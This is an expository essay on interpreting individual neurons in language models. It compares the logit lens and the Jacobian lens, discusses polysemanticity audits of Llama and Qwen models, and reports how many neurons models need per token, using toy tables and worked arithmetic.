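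Removing one group, labelled "state name bias", had quite different effects on different questions. It left the probability of *Austin* at 94.1%. When the right answer was *Sacramento*, its probability fell to 74.2%, while most other removals left it near 93%. When the right answer was *Atlanta*, the model ranked *Atlanta* first with this group removed and *Georgia* first under every other removal. Describing the group as promoting state names explains the *Atlanta* result well, but it doesn't explain why the probability of *Sacramento* fell and that of *Los* rose the most.

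### One group's output is the next group's input

A neuron's direct contribution to what a later neuron reads is, apart from rescaling,

*a* × (*w* · *r*)

where *r* is the later neuron's read weights. This is the formula for its direct effect on a token's logit, with *r* in place of the token's column in the unembedding matrix. A neuron's "output" can therefore mean its effect on the next word or its effect on another neuron, and in the middle of a computation the second is often more important.

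The Texas neurons fire when the prompt mentions a city in Texas, and they cause later neurons to promote *Austin*. "Texas" is therefore both the result of the Dallas neurons' action and the situation that the "say Austin" neurons respond to. Whether the Texas neurons encode a situation or the result of an action depends on which of these two groups they are described relative to.

An automatic tool described the strongest neuron in Llama's "say a capital" group as firing on "is" in passages about state capitals, which describes its input. Arora and colleagues classified the neuron by its effect. By varying this neuron alone, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. Both descriptions are right, because "is" often comes just before the name of a capital in such passages.

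Several later groups can also use the output of a single group. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the expression "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", which it completed with *27*. The features for "4 + 5" promoted *9* as the answer, as they would in a simple sum. But the multiplication sign also activated features that used the 9 as an intermediate value and led to *27*. The same output thus helped one later group and interfered with another. Someone who knew only that these features promote *9* would mistake their activity for an error.

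The distinction is sharper at the ends of the network, although at each end only the trigger or only the effect is easy to describe. With ADAG, Arora and colleagues sampled 128 random neurons from every layer of Llama. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. The outputs showed the opposite pattern. In layer 0, the neuron that contributed most to the next word was at an earlier position more than half the time, so its effect had to pass through attention first. A layer 0 neuron that fires mainly on *Houston* has a clear trigger but diffuse effects, while a layer 31 neuron has a clear effect on the logits but a trigger that may depend on the whole prompt.

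Even in the middle layers, the direction for outputting a word can differ from the direction for reasoning from it. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared two directions for each of 203 words in Gemma-3-4B. The first was the word's column in the unembedding matrix, which the logit lens uses. The second came from the Jacobian lens, which carries that column back through the average effect of the later layers to find the change at an earlier layer that would, on average, most increase the word's final score. The cosine between the two averaged 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33.

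The two directions also had different uses. In prompts that asked for a country's capital, adding the logit-lens direction for another capital at the last token made that capital the top answer for at least 90% of prompts from layer 7 onwards. The Jacobian-lens direction did so only from layer 28. Swapping Jacobian-lens directions at the country's own token made the model reason from a different country 73% of the time, compared with 2% for logit-lens directions. So situation and action are still distinct in the middle of this model, but the distinction is between directions in the stream. Zahedi and colleagues did not test whether individual neurons write only one kind of direction.

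A neuron's effect also depends on where in the prompt it fires. In the Dallas prompt, replacing Texas with California at the token *Dallas* in layer 21 changed the model's answer from *Austin* (92%) to *Sacramento* (89%). *Texas* is also readable at the last token, in layer 25, but the model doesn't use the state there in two-step questions. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) reports a similar division in Qwen2.5-7B for questions about the capital of a city's country. Replacing the whole residual-stream vector at the city's last token changed the answer in 82–84% of prompts in layers 4 to 12, and in none at layer 24. At the last token of the prompt, the same replacement changed at most 5% of answers up to layer 20 and all of them at layer 24. By layer 24 the model had completed the second step, so the replacement copied in a finished answer.

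### Can a group have a role that its members lack?

The label "say Austin" describes three neurons together, and it may not fit each of them. Arora and colleagues describe one of the three as responding to words ending in *un*. A toy example shows how a group of such neurons could still promote *Austin*:

| | *Austin* | *Boston* | *Houston* | *Texas* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | +1 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
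| Neuron 2 | +1 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| All three | +3 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

A logit lens on each of the three neurons would rank a different word first, none of them *Austin*, but *Austin* ranks first when the neurons fire together. Each neuron contributes to this effect, but nobody would guess it from any one write vector.

In other cases the members may have no measurable effect alone. Suppose two Texas neurons together raise the logit of *Austin* by 4. What happens when one or both are removed depends on how later neurons combine them:

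| Later neurons | Remove first | Remove second | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| add the two contributions | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| need only one of them | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| need both | −4 | −4 | −4 |

In the second row, ablating one neuron at a time would make it seem that neither has any effect. In the third, each neuron would seem responsible for the whole effect, so adding the separate results would give twice the true total. One can distinguish these cases only by ablating the neurons both separately and together.

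The comparison has to use logits, because probabilities can make independent effects look like an interaction. Suppose the logit for *Austin* is 6 higher than that of the only other candidate, and two neurons each contribute 4 to that difference. Removing one neuron lowers the probability of *Austin* from 99.8% to 88%, and removing both lowers it to 12%. The second removal seems to have a much larger effect, even though each removal reduces the difference by the same 4 logits.

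The available results point to both kinds of group. In the "say a capital" group, one neuron can change most answers by itself, so the role doesn't depend on the whole group. Control of the output language looks more collective. When Arora and colleagues prompted Llama for antonyms in nine languages, they found hundreds of neurons that tracked the language but none that controlled it alone. In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues changed the language of the answer by swapping a whole group of language features. These results come from different models and units, so the contrast is only suggestive.

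Selection can also easily produce a group effect. If researchers choose neurons because they contributed to *Austin* in the Dallas prompt, removing them will usually lower the model's score for *Austin* in that prompt, whatever else they do. A better test of the "say Austin" label would use new passages where *Austin* is likely for another reason, such as a biography that mentions a man called Austin. If the three neurons promote the word there too, their output role extends beyond geography, but if different neurons do so instead, the label describes only what the three did in one question.

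## Neurons that write the same word in unrelated contexts

If a "say Austin" neuron also promoted the word in a biography of a man called Austin, its output role would be wider than geography. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron of this kind for the name *John*. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes *John* both when the model has to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention *John*. The description may be accurate about the contexts but omit the word they share, as with Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron, which often fires before *boat*.

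Listing only the tokens that this neuron's write vector *w* promotes would also have been misleading, because *John* would be at the other end of the list. The neuron is gated, and whenever its gate is open its activation is negative, so it adds a negative multiple of *w*. Suppose the gate reading is 3 and the other reading is −2. Swish turns 3 into about 2.86, which makes the activation about −5.7. If *w* lowers the logit of *John* by 0.5 per unit, the neuron raises that logit by about 2.9.

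Shone and Dunlap asked whether such neurons are typical. They examined three common reasons for giving up on interpreting individual neurons: one neuron fires on unrelated inputs, representations change from layer to layer, and facts are spread over many neurons. In each case they looked at what neurons contribute to the output and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They read the outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, so their results depend partly on what that lens can detect.

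### How the Jacobian lens works

The logit lens treats an internal vector as though the model had no more layers to run. The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), first estimates what the remaining layers would do to the vector. For a given layer, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on a text and choose a token position *t*.
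2. Calculate how a tiny change to each entry of the residual stream at *t* would change each entry of the final residual stream, both at *t* and at every later position *t*′. For each pair of positions, this gives a square table of slopes, called a Jacobian matrix.
3. Average these matrices over all pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts that resemble the model's training data.

The result is one matrix *J* per layer. Ignoring the final rescaling step, a neuron's estimated effect on a token's logit is

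*a* × (*u* · *Jw*)

where *u* is the token's column in the unembedding matrix, as before. If *J* left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Computing *J* takes a lot of work, although only once per model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) puts it at one forward pass and *d* backward passes per text, where *d* is the length of the residual stream.

A toy residual stream with three entries shows how the logit lens and the J-lens differ. The first entry feeds the logit of *John*, the second feeds *Mary*, and the third feeds no logit. In half of all contexts, a later layer adds twice the third entry to the first, and in the other half it adds nothing. On average, (0, 0, 1) becomes (1, 0, 1). For a neuron with the write vector (0, 0, 1), the logit lens gives both names a score of zero, while the J-lens gives *John* a score of 1. The J-lens score reflects a real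 effect that the logit lens leaves out, but it averages over contexts where the effect is 2 and contexts where it is 0.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged deliberately, to find what a vector generally disposes the model to output rather than its effect in one passage. Because the average includes later positions, the lens also picks up words that the model may output later. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", using a Gemma model with 34 layers. The logit lens shows fillers such as *been* and *not* for many layers, and *spider* only after layer 26. With the J-lens, *spiders* appears at layer 21 and ranks first in layers 22 to 24, before words such as *legs* and *claws* overtake it.

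Finding *spider* in a list doesn't prove that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by swapping the J-lens direction for *spider* with the one for *ant*, and the model's answer to a question about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. Few J-lens directions have been tested this way, so a J-lens reading of a neuron is still a hypothesis about its effect, though a good one, and ablation can check it.

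### What the lens leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues found the J-lens readings noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model they studied. If the same is true of Llama, the lens can reveal little about neurons in about the first ten of its 32 layers, where a neuron's trigger is easiest to describe and its effect is hardest to describe.

Averaging causes part of the trouble. Suppose a vector raises the logit of *John* by 1 at 999 positions, and at one unusual position the calculated slope is −2,000. The average over all 1,000 positions is about −1, so a single position has reversed the sign. In an October 2026 update from Anthropic, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a modified version, the J++ lens, that handles such positions. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each cluster, and combines the matrices with learned weights that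 mostly discard the clusters with poor readings. It also uses a different rule for working backwards through the layers, taken from an earlier variant called the R-lens, and filters spurious tokens out of the final list. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor. But it would be a less neutral test of whether neurons are readable, because its makers selected for readable output.

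The J-lens may not work at all in small models. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* compared it with the logit lens in two versions of GPT-2. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, where it won the remaining layer by a single rank (220 against 221). Using more data didn't help. GPT-2 is tiny, and Gurnee and colleagues worked with large commercial models, so the failure doesn't carry over directly to Llama. They also found that the logit lens captures much of the same structure in their models, though less reliably. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, and the *John* neuron is in layer 28 of a model whose last layer is 31, so the example hardly depends on the choice of lens, although claims about the middle layers do.

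A more basic limitation of the lens is that its output is limited to words, and much of what a model computes may not be suited to that form. mischief defines a lens loosely as something that turns activations into "somewhat human-interpretable" output, usually scores for tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from a few J-lens directions, typically no more than 25, the reconstruction never accounted for more than 10% of the variation. They measured whole activations rather than write vectors, so the share for single neurons could be quite different.

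The small part strongly affects the model's output. In one experiment, the model had to pick an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. The researchers took the model's internal vector for a different item and split it into the part that J-lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. Swapping in the first part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at the same strength.

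But some influences on the output don't show up in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-lens direction for *Spanish* with the one for *French*. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, so whatever kept the text in Spanish did not depend on the direction labeled *Spanish*. Similarly, when a passage needed an adjective next, the model supplied one, but *adjective* did not appear in the lens readings unless the question was about parts of speech.

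This makes it harder to count a neuron's functions. If a neuron promotes *lawyer* and also helps keep the text in Spanish, it has two unrelated functions, but the J-lens might well detect only the first.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* cites a finding that the lens also preferentially picks out directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay the same across positions and contexts. It favours consistent effects because it averages over contexts. If a vector raises *John* by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, its average effect is zero and the lens shows nothing. The lens would therefore miss a neuron whose output later layers use in opposite ways, even though such a neuron would be one of the clearest counterexamples to the idea that each neuron has a single output meaning. Ablating the neuron in individual contexts would reveal these opposing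 effects.

### Two concepts at once

Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That is far less than a reader would expect from the jumble of topics in lists of top-activating passages. If the figure is right, neurons that seem to respond to a mix of topics usually don't add a mix of concepts at any one moment, and neurons like the toy example that promoted both *lights* and *yoghurt* are rare.

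"At once" is a narrower condition than "ever", however. The three toy neurons from the beginning show where the two differ, counting only the tokens that a neuron raises:

| Toy neuron | After *traffic* | After *strawberry* | Two unrelated things at once | Two unrelated things ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain, first write vector | *jam* | *jam* | no | no |
| plain, second write vector | *lights* and *yoghurt* | *lights* and *yoghurt* | yes | yes |
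| gated | *lights* | *yoghurt* | no | yes |

The gated neuron would pass Shone and Dunlap's test every time, even though it has two unrelated functions. A neuron that fires with only one sign, like the *John* neuron, can vary less in this way because it writes the same vector everywhere, changing only in strength. If the J-lens shows both *lights* and *yoghurt* in that vector once, it always will.

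The lens and ablation can still give different results for what such a neuron contributed. In a traffic report, *yoghurt* may be so unlikely that the second toy neuron's boost to it makes no visible difference. The J-lens would still include *yoghurt* in the contribution, but someone who switched the neuron off and looked for changes in the prediction would notice only *lights* and record one concept. In a recipe, the same person would record only *yoghurt*, so the neuron would never appear mixed. Shone and Dunlap used both lens readings and ablation, which is better than relying on either alone. Ignoring effects too small to notice seems reasonable for predicting what a model will write, but it is too lenient a test of whether the neuron is a clean unit, because the other half of the write vector is still there and will affect the prediction in some other text.

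The figure is also a share of cases, not of neurons. In a sample of 5,000 cases, 50 from each of 100 neurons, a rate of 1% means that 50 cases are mixed. These could all come from one neuron that is mixed in all 50 of its cases, with the other 99 never mixed. They could also come from 50 different neurons, so that half the neurons in the sample are sometimes mixed. Tigges and colleagues, who sort each neuron's roles into "modes", come closer to counting everything a neuron does.

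Cases that nobody can interpret complicate the count further. If 40 cases out of 100 had no readable contribution and one was mixed, the rate would be 1% of all cases but 1.7% of the readable ones. The 40 unreadable cases would not be evidence of clean neurons, because those neurons might be doing one thing that has no name, or several things. A low rate of mixing would probably be easiest to obtain and least informative in early layers, where the lens is noisy.

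Finally, someone has to judge which concepts are unrelated. A lenient judge can connect almost any two words, and could also find a common theme in the contexts that activate many polysemantic neurons. A fair comparison would have the same judge assess a neuron's contexts and its promoted tokens, using the same instructions. It would also include some lists that combine items from two different neurons, to measure how often the judge notices.

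### Two Johns

The evangelist and the password cracker share only the name *John*, so whether the neuron has one output meaning depends on whether that name counts as a meaning or just a string of letters.

The J-lens can't distinguish these cases, because it has one direction per token. "John the Ripper" and "John the Apostle" begin with the same token, so both would show up as *John*. *J-Space* lists ambiguous words and concepts that don't fit into one token among the method's weak points. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), which uses the lens to study mathematical concepts, reports its results for multi-token names separately.

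The distinction may hardly matter in layer 28, because only three layers follow and the unembedding matrix has a single column for *John*, whichever John the text is about. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the last few layers of Claude, the J-lens readings switch from the concepts the model has been working with to the token it is about to output. The neuron is therefore probably best described as performing one action, promoting the token *John*.

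The distinction would matter more in a middle layer, where later neurons might use the vector to recall other facts. A vector that meant only "some John or other" would be as likely to bring up fishermen as password files. One could test whether a neuron writes a string or a person by giving the model a French text about the fourth Gospel, where the author's name is *Jean*, and an English text about John Deere tractors. A neuron for the string should promote *John* before *Deere* and do nothing useful in the French text. A neuron for the evangelist should help in the French text but not promote *John* before *Deere*.

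A reader who treats every token as a single concept will count a neuron for *bank* as clean, even if the word means a riverbank in one text and a mortgage lender in another. This isn't a mistake, since the neuron has the same effect on the next token in both texts. But "one concept" can be a much weaker claim on the output side than it sounds, because many English words have several unrelated senses, and grouping contexts by the next word combines them.

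The *John* neuron's two contexts may also share an input property. Earlier layers may already have made *John* likely by layer 28, and the neuron may only be reinforcing that prediction, as GPT-2's *an* neuron seems to do. Checking the neuron's weights could settle this. Since it promotes *John* by adding a negative multiple of *w*, *w* must point away from *John*. If its second set of read weights, *v*, also points away from *John*, then a stream that leans towards *John* gives a negative reading, and the neuron pushes the stream further towards *John*. Gerstner and Schütze would call this an enrichment neuron. Earlier layers would then have mapped both contexts to *John*, and the interesting question would be which neurons did that.

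### Moving a write vector to another layer

A neuron's contribution stays in the residual stream after its layer unless something later cancels it. If the vector it writes meant *Texas* in layer 12 and something else in layer 25, no single description of the neuron's output would be right. The architecture allows this because, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out, each layer can store a concept along whatever direction is convenient for the next computation, and only the last layers have to match the unembedding matrix.

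Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output nevertheless keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. If the vector that a neuron adds in layer 12 stands for *Texas*, adding it in layer 18 instead should still push the model towards Texas. This is stronger evidence than two similar lists of words, because it shows how the model responds to the moved vector.

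The layers may use the same direction for a word because later neurons can then read it more easily. A neuron in layer 20 takes one dot product with the residual stream, which contains contributions from all earlier layers. If neurons in layers 5 and 15 both write *Texas* along the same direction, one set of read weights picks up both. If they use different directions, the layer-20 neuron has to respond to each separately, which makes it more likely to respond to other things by accident.

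The finding seems to conflict with the reason for having a J-lens, which is that the logit lens fails in earlier layers. Zahedi and colleagues' comparison of the two lenses in Gemma helps to reconcile them. A word's logit-lens direction is the same at every layer. Based on the average cosines they measured, its J-lens direction is about 87 degrees from the logit-lens direction at layer 8, 72 at layer 20 and 38 at layer 33. The J-lens directions at layers 8 and 20 could therefore be nearly identical, with as little as 15 degrees between them. Those at layers 8 and 33 must be at least 49 degrees apart, a cosine of at most 0.66. So a word's J-lens direction could stay almost the same through the middle of the network and change only towards the end.

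*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in nine small GPT-2-type models. Through most of the network, computation takes place in directions nearly perpendicular to those the unembedding matrix reads. Only the last few feed-forward layers write the prediction into the readable directions, and they assemble it there instead of gradually rotating earlier content into place. Shone and Dunlap's finding about "most layers" is consistent with this, as long as the exceptions are at the ends of the network. This arrangement would also explain why so many middle-layer neurons look meaningless through the logit lens even though their outputs may be quite stable.

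### Facts and the neurons that recall them

Third, Shone and Dunlap found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. This supports half of the old objection, that facts are distributed. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and the model reaches the answer along several paths that a person can follow.

A model can still recall a fact after losing several of the neurons that support it, even if each neuron represents only one thing. If the right answer leads its closest rival by 6 logits and each of the strongest neurons adds 0.5 to that lead, removing twelve of them only produces a tie. So a fact's resistance to ablation is not evidence that its neurons represent mixtures.

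Garcia and colleagues built key-value memories with random read weights, which could store a fact exactly even though no neuron had any meaning on its own. If trained models worked that way, the neurons that contributed to "the author of the fourth Gospel" would promote *John* along with a random assortment of answers to other questions. Shone and Dunlap's tracing suggests that Llama is more orderly than this.

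How much more orderly these neurons look depends on what counts as related. A neuron selected for contributing to *John* will tend to have *John* or something like it among its promoted tokens, so a reader who knows the fact will see a connection. One could correct for this by hiding the answer token and asking a judge to identify which of ten facts the neurons came from, using only the remaining tokens. If the neurons represent related concepts, such as the Bible or authorship, the judge should do much better than one in ten.

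### Neurons as detectors and as steering vectors

In the second part of the study, Shone and Dunlap tested the two sides of a neuron separately, though their purpose was practical. They had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons based on their top-activating passages, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings. They then used the neurons' activations to detect harmful text, which depends only on the input side, and separately used the neurons' write vectors to steer models, which depends only on the output side.

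As detectors, the neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. One would expect this difference if a neuron's write vector matched a single usable concept more closely than the contexts that activate it do.

Another possible explanation is that harmful text is a broad category, and a neuron may have a clear trigger that covers only part of it. If there were five equally common kinds of harmful text and a neuron fired on only one, it would miss 80% of the examples. A trained classifier can combine many signals to cover all five. A steering method usually adds just one vector, so a single neuron is at less of a disadvantage in that comparison. The trained steering methods may also be weak baselines. On the AxBench tests described earlier, plain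 prompting beat steering with SAE features by a wide margin.

Steering also bypasses the gate, so a neuron whose triggers have no clear pattern can steer as well as one whose triggers do. These neurons were the best candidates from a very large pool. Their success shows that some write vectors have a clear, usable effect, but it is much weaker evidence about a neuron picked at random.

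## How many jobs a neuron has: audits of Qwen models

Shone and Dunlap picked their steering neurons from a very large pool, so those neurons are weak evidence about a typical one. Researchers at Goodfire have used Qwen models to try to estimate how many jobs neurons have in general, first in an October 2026 essay by Cammarata and then in a companion paper by Tigges and colleagues in November.

### One main job for 90% of poles

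Cammarata audited Qwen3-32B, counting poles rather than whole neurons. By his preliminary estimate, about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He recalls that the automated study he started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two studies used different tools, models and standards, so the rise can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

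Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. The gated toy neuron that promoted *lights* when its activation was positive and *yoghurt* when it was negative would count as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have one job, and a neuron's two poles are independent of each other, then both poles have one job each in 81% of neurons, and in some of those neurons the two jobs are unrelated. The unexplained 2–4% is also a large number of poles. It would be about 18,000 to 35,000 in a model the size of Qwen3-8B, which has 884,736.

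Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on several thresholds the auditor sets, above all the weakest activation that counts. One neuron's strong activations are about Donald Trump, while its weak ones include MAGA hats and people connected with him. The *Titanic* neuron's weak activations include voyages in general and steam engines. To illustrate the choice of threshold, suppose a made-up version of that neuron reads a text of a million tokens, and its activation is 10 on 100 tokens about the *Titanic*, 3 on 900 tokens about other voyages, and close to zero everywhere else.

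| Activations that count | Tokens about the *Titanic* | Tokens about other voyages |
|---|---|---|
| the top 0.01% | 100 | 0 |
| the top 0.1% | 100 | 900 |
| at least half the maximum | 100 | 0 |
| at least a quarter of the maximum | 100 | 900 |

An auditor would write "the *Titanic*" under the strict cut-offs and "sea voyages, especially the *Titanic*" under the loose ones, and would record one main job either way. This matches Cammarata's experience that weak activations mostly add related things. If the 900 weaker tokens had been about cheese, the verdict would have depended entirely on the cut-off. The weak activations are not obviously negligible, since they total 2,700 in this example, against 1,000 for the strong ones.

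A percentile cut-off can also select different examples from a cut-off set as a fraction of the maximum. A neuron that fires on every comma is active on several per cent of all tokens, so the top 0.01% would show a tiny and perhaps unrepresentative part of what it does. Cammarata would prefer a cut-off suited to each neuron's own range and is "somewhat against" a standard rule for all neurons. That is reasonable for understanding one neuron, but it makes a percentage harder to interpret, since an auditor who sets the cut-off after looking at the neuron can more easily conclude that it has one job.

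He doesn't put much weight on the number. He had removed it, but restored it because early reviewers felt lost without one. In the small samples of neurons he examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

It isn't clear what counts as a "job" in this audit. The Trump and *Titanic* examples describe contexts. But when some of the *Titanic* neuron's contexts seemed unrelated, Cammarata explained them by an effect, the word *boat* coming next. So a neuron apparently counts as having one job if either its contexts or its outputs belong together. Allowing either makes the test easier to pass. If a reader would find a theme in the contexts of one in five arbitrary mixtures, and independently in the outputs of one in five, then 36% of the mixtures would pass.

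### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new triggers from its earlier ones. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy", which contains them, and later "do it yourself", which does not. Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two triggers with no visible connection, although each step was small. He and his co-authors first described the idea in a 2021 paper on image-and-text models, before he had watched neurons develop during training.

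"Diy" shares a string of letters with "iy" but only a meaning with "do it yourself", so no single input property covers all three. A single output might cover them, and the way networks learn gives some reason to expect this.

Take a plain neuron that is active on some text. Let *h* be the direction in which the layer's output would have to move to make the right next token more likely. One step of ordinary training then changes the neuron's weights by

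change in *r* = *η* × (*h* · *w*) × *x*

change in *w* = *η* × *a* × *h*

where *η* is a small step size. According to the first line, the neuron comes to respond more strongly to a text only if its present write vector already helps there. So if a "diy" neuron promotes words such as *project* and *shelves*, training will tend to make it fire after "do it yourself" too, where the same words are useful. An offshoot that starts like this shares an output effect with the rest of the neuron.

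The second line works against this. Once the neuron fires in a new context, its write vector shifts towards the output that helps there, and the neuron then writes that addition in every context where it fires. A neuron could start with a single output, spread to new contexts, and still end up promoting some words that are out of place, like the *yoghurt* in the traffic report. The equations don't determine which tendency is stronger in a real model.

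Recursive generalization is also easy to see after the fact, because a chain of associations can link almost any two topics. "Traffic" leads to "traffic jam", "jam" to strawberry jam, and so to breakfast, which would make the report's first toy neuron a case of natural growth. Copies of the network saved during training can show whether the links appeared in the right order. The neuron should respond to "diy" before "do it yourself", and a proposed chain is wrong if its middle link never appeared. Cammarata says he has now watched neurons grow in this way, and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. A count of how many chains appeared in the order someone had predicted would be more convincing.

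### Sorting a neuron's firings into modes

Tigges and colleagues characterize a neuron's job more precisely, by the computation it takes part in, and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. For a given firing, they trace a small circuit made up of the upstream neurons that drove it and the downstream neurons that used the result. They then cluster the neuron's circuits, and each cluster is a mode.

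Suppose the neuron that promotes *jam* sits in the middle of a deep network, and consider three of its firings:

| Text | Driven by neurons for | Used by neurons for |
|---|---|---|
| a traffic report | roads and cars | delays |
| a breakfast recipe | strawberries | things to spread on toast |
| a complaint about a bridge | roads and cars | delays |

The first and third firings belong to one mode and the second to another. Someone reading the contexts would also count two jobs, but someone applying the logit lens to the write vector would count only one, the word *jam*.

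A mode links a kind of trigger to a kind of use. "One mode" is the strictest of the three standards because a neuron that meets it should have one kind of context and one kind of effect, while a neuron with a single effect may still have several modes. ADAG applied a similar rule, grouping two neurons only if both their inputs and their effects matched. Deciding how alike two circuits must be to fall into the same cluster is still a matter of judgement.

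By this standard, Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either one mode or one that is overwhelmingly more causally important than the others. The rest have a small number of modes that the method can identify. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. This claim is more modest than the claim that 90% of neurons have one main job, although it concerns a different model and a stricter unit. It also differs from Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron rarely writes two unrelated concepts at once, because a neuron can have five modes and use only one at a time.

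Any clustering method will find few clusters if its threshold is loose enough, so Tigges and colleagues compare the number of modes in neurons with the number in random directions. A random direction is a weighted mixture of many neurons, and its highest values should come from different neurons in different texts. If individual neurons are natural units, random directions should have more modes, or vaguer ones. If random directions had just as few, the small number found in neurons would be a product of the clustering.

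### Colorado, commas and tornadoes

One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado, which could be mistaken for a punctuation detector. American place names such as "Boulder, Colorado" put a comma before the state, so a neuron that helps the model predict *Colorado* should fire on that comma. A reader who looked only at the tokens where the neuron fires most strongly would label it "comma", but that label would not explain why it doesn't fire on many other commas. Tracing the neuron's inputs and outputs would show that it responds to the names of towns and helps predict the state.

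The same neuron has a rare second mode for tornadoes. This could be an offshoot of the kind Cammarata describes, with at least two possible origins. The link may be subject matter, since tornadoes strike eastern Colorado, or spelling, since *Colorado* and *tornado* both end in *-ado*. If it is spelling, the neuron should also react a little to *avocado* and *desperado*. If it is subject matter, the neuron should react a little to hailstorms and blizzards. The mode label alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the two imply different things about what the neuron does.

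An audit based on samples of a neuron's strong firings counts common modes well but can easily miss rare ones. If one in 200 strong firings belongs to a second mode, a sample of 25 will contain none 88% of the time, and a sample of 100 will contain none 61% of the time. This hardly matters for predicting ordinary text, because a mode that is seldom active has little effect on the average. It matters more to anyone who wants to know whether a model contains some unusual behaviour.

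### How many neurons a model needs per token

All these descriptions concern strong activations, so they are useful only if the weak ones can be ignored. Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass, the model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by 2.9%.

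If the loss had been 2, for example, it would have risen to about 2.06, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by around 6%. That is a small drop given that more than nine tenths of the activations were discarded. They also found that neurons exert most of their influence on later layers when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. The weak activations had the larger total in the made-up *Titanic* example, but this result suggests that such a total is a poor guide to importance.

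The result came from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post by a pseudonymous group on the forum LessWrong, extended the test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The group fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, the share fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number rose everywhere:

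| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The two trends are compatible because the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. The kept neurons are a small proportion of the total, but calling them "sparse" is misleading because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to explain one token. Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits, of about 200 neurons, because those circuits explained only the contrast between singular and plural, while the neurons kept here have to support the whole prediction.

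Part of the rise may come from how the test sets its limit. Larger models have lower losses, so a limit of 2.9% of the loss is stricter for them in absolute terms. The limit is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3 and 0.058 for one with a loss of 2. This difference may account for some of the extra neurons, but it seems unlikely to explain a 20-fold increase.

inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues had kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer, or 7.8%, and left alone a "shared expert" that processes every token. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. (This fits a shared expert of about 512 neurons, since 832 out of 4,608 is 18%.) Ranking all of them together brings the requirement down to 12%, which is still sparse, but half as many again as the published share.

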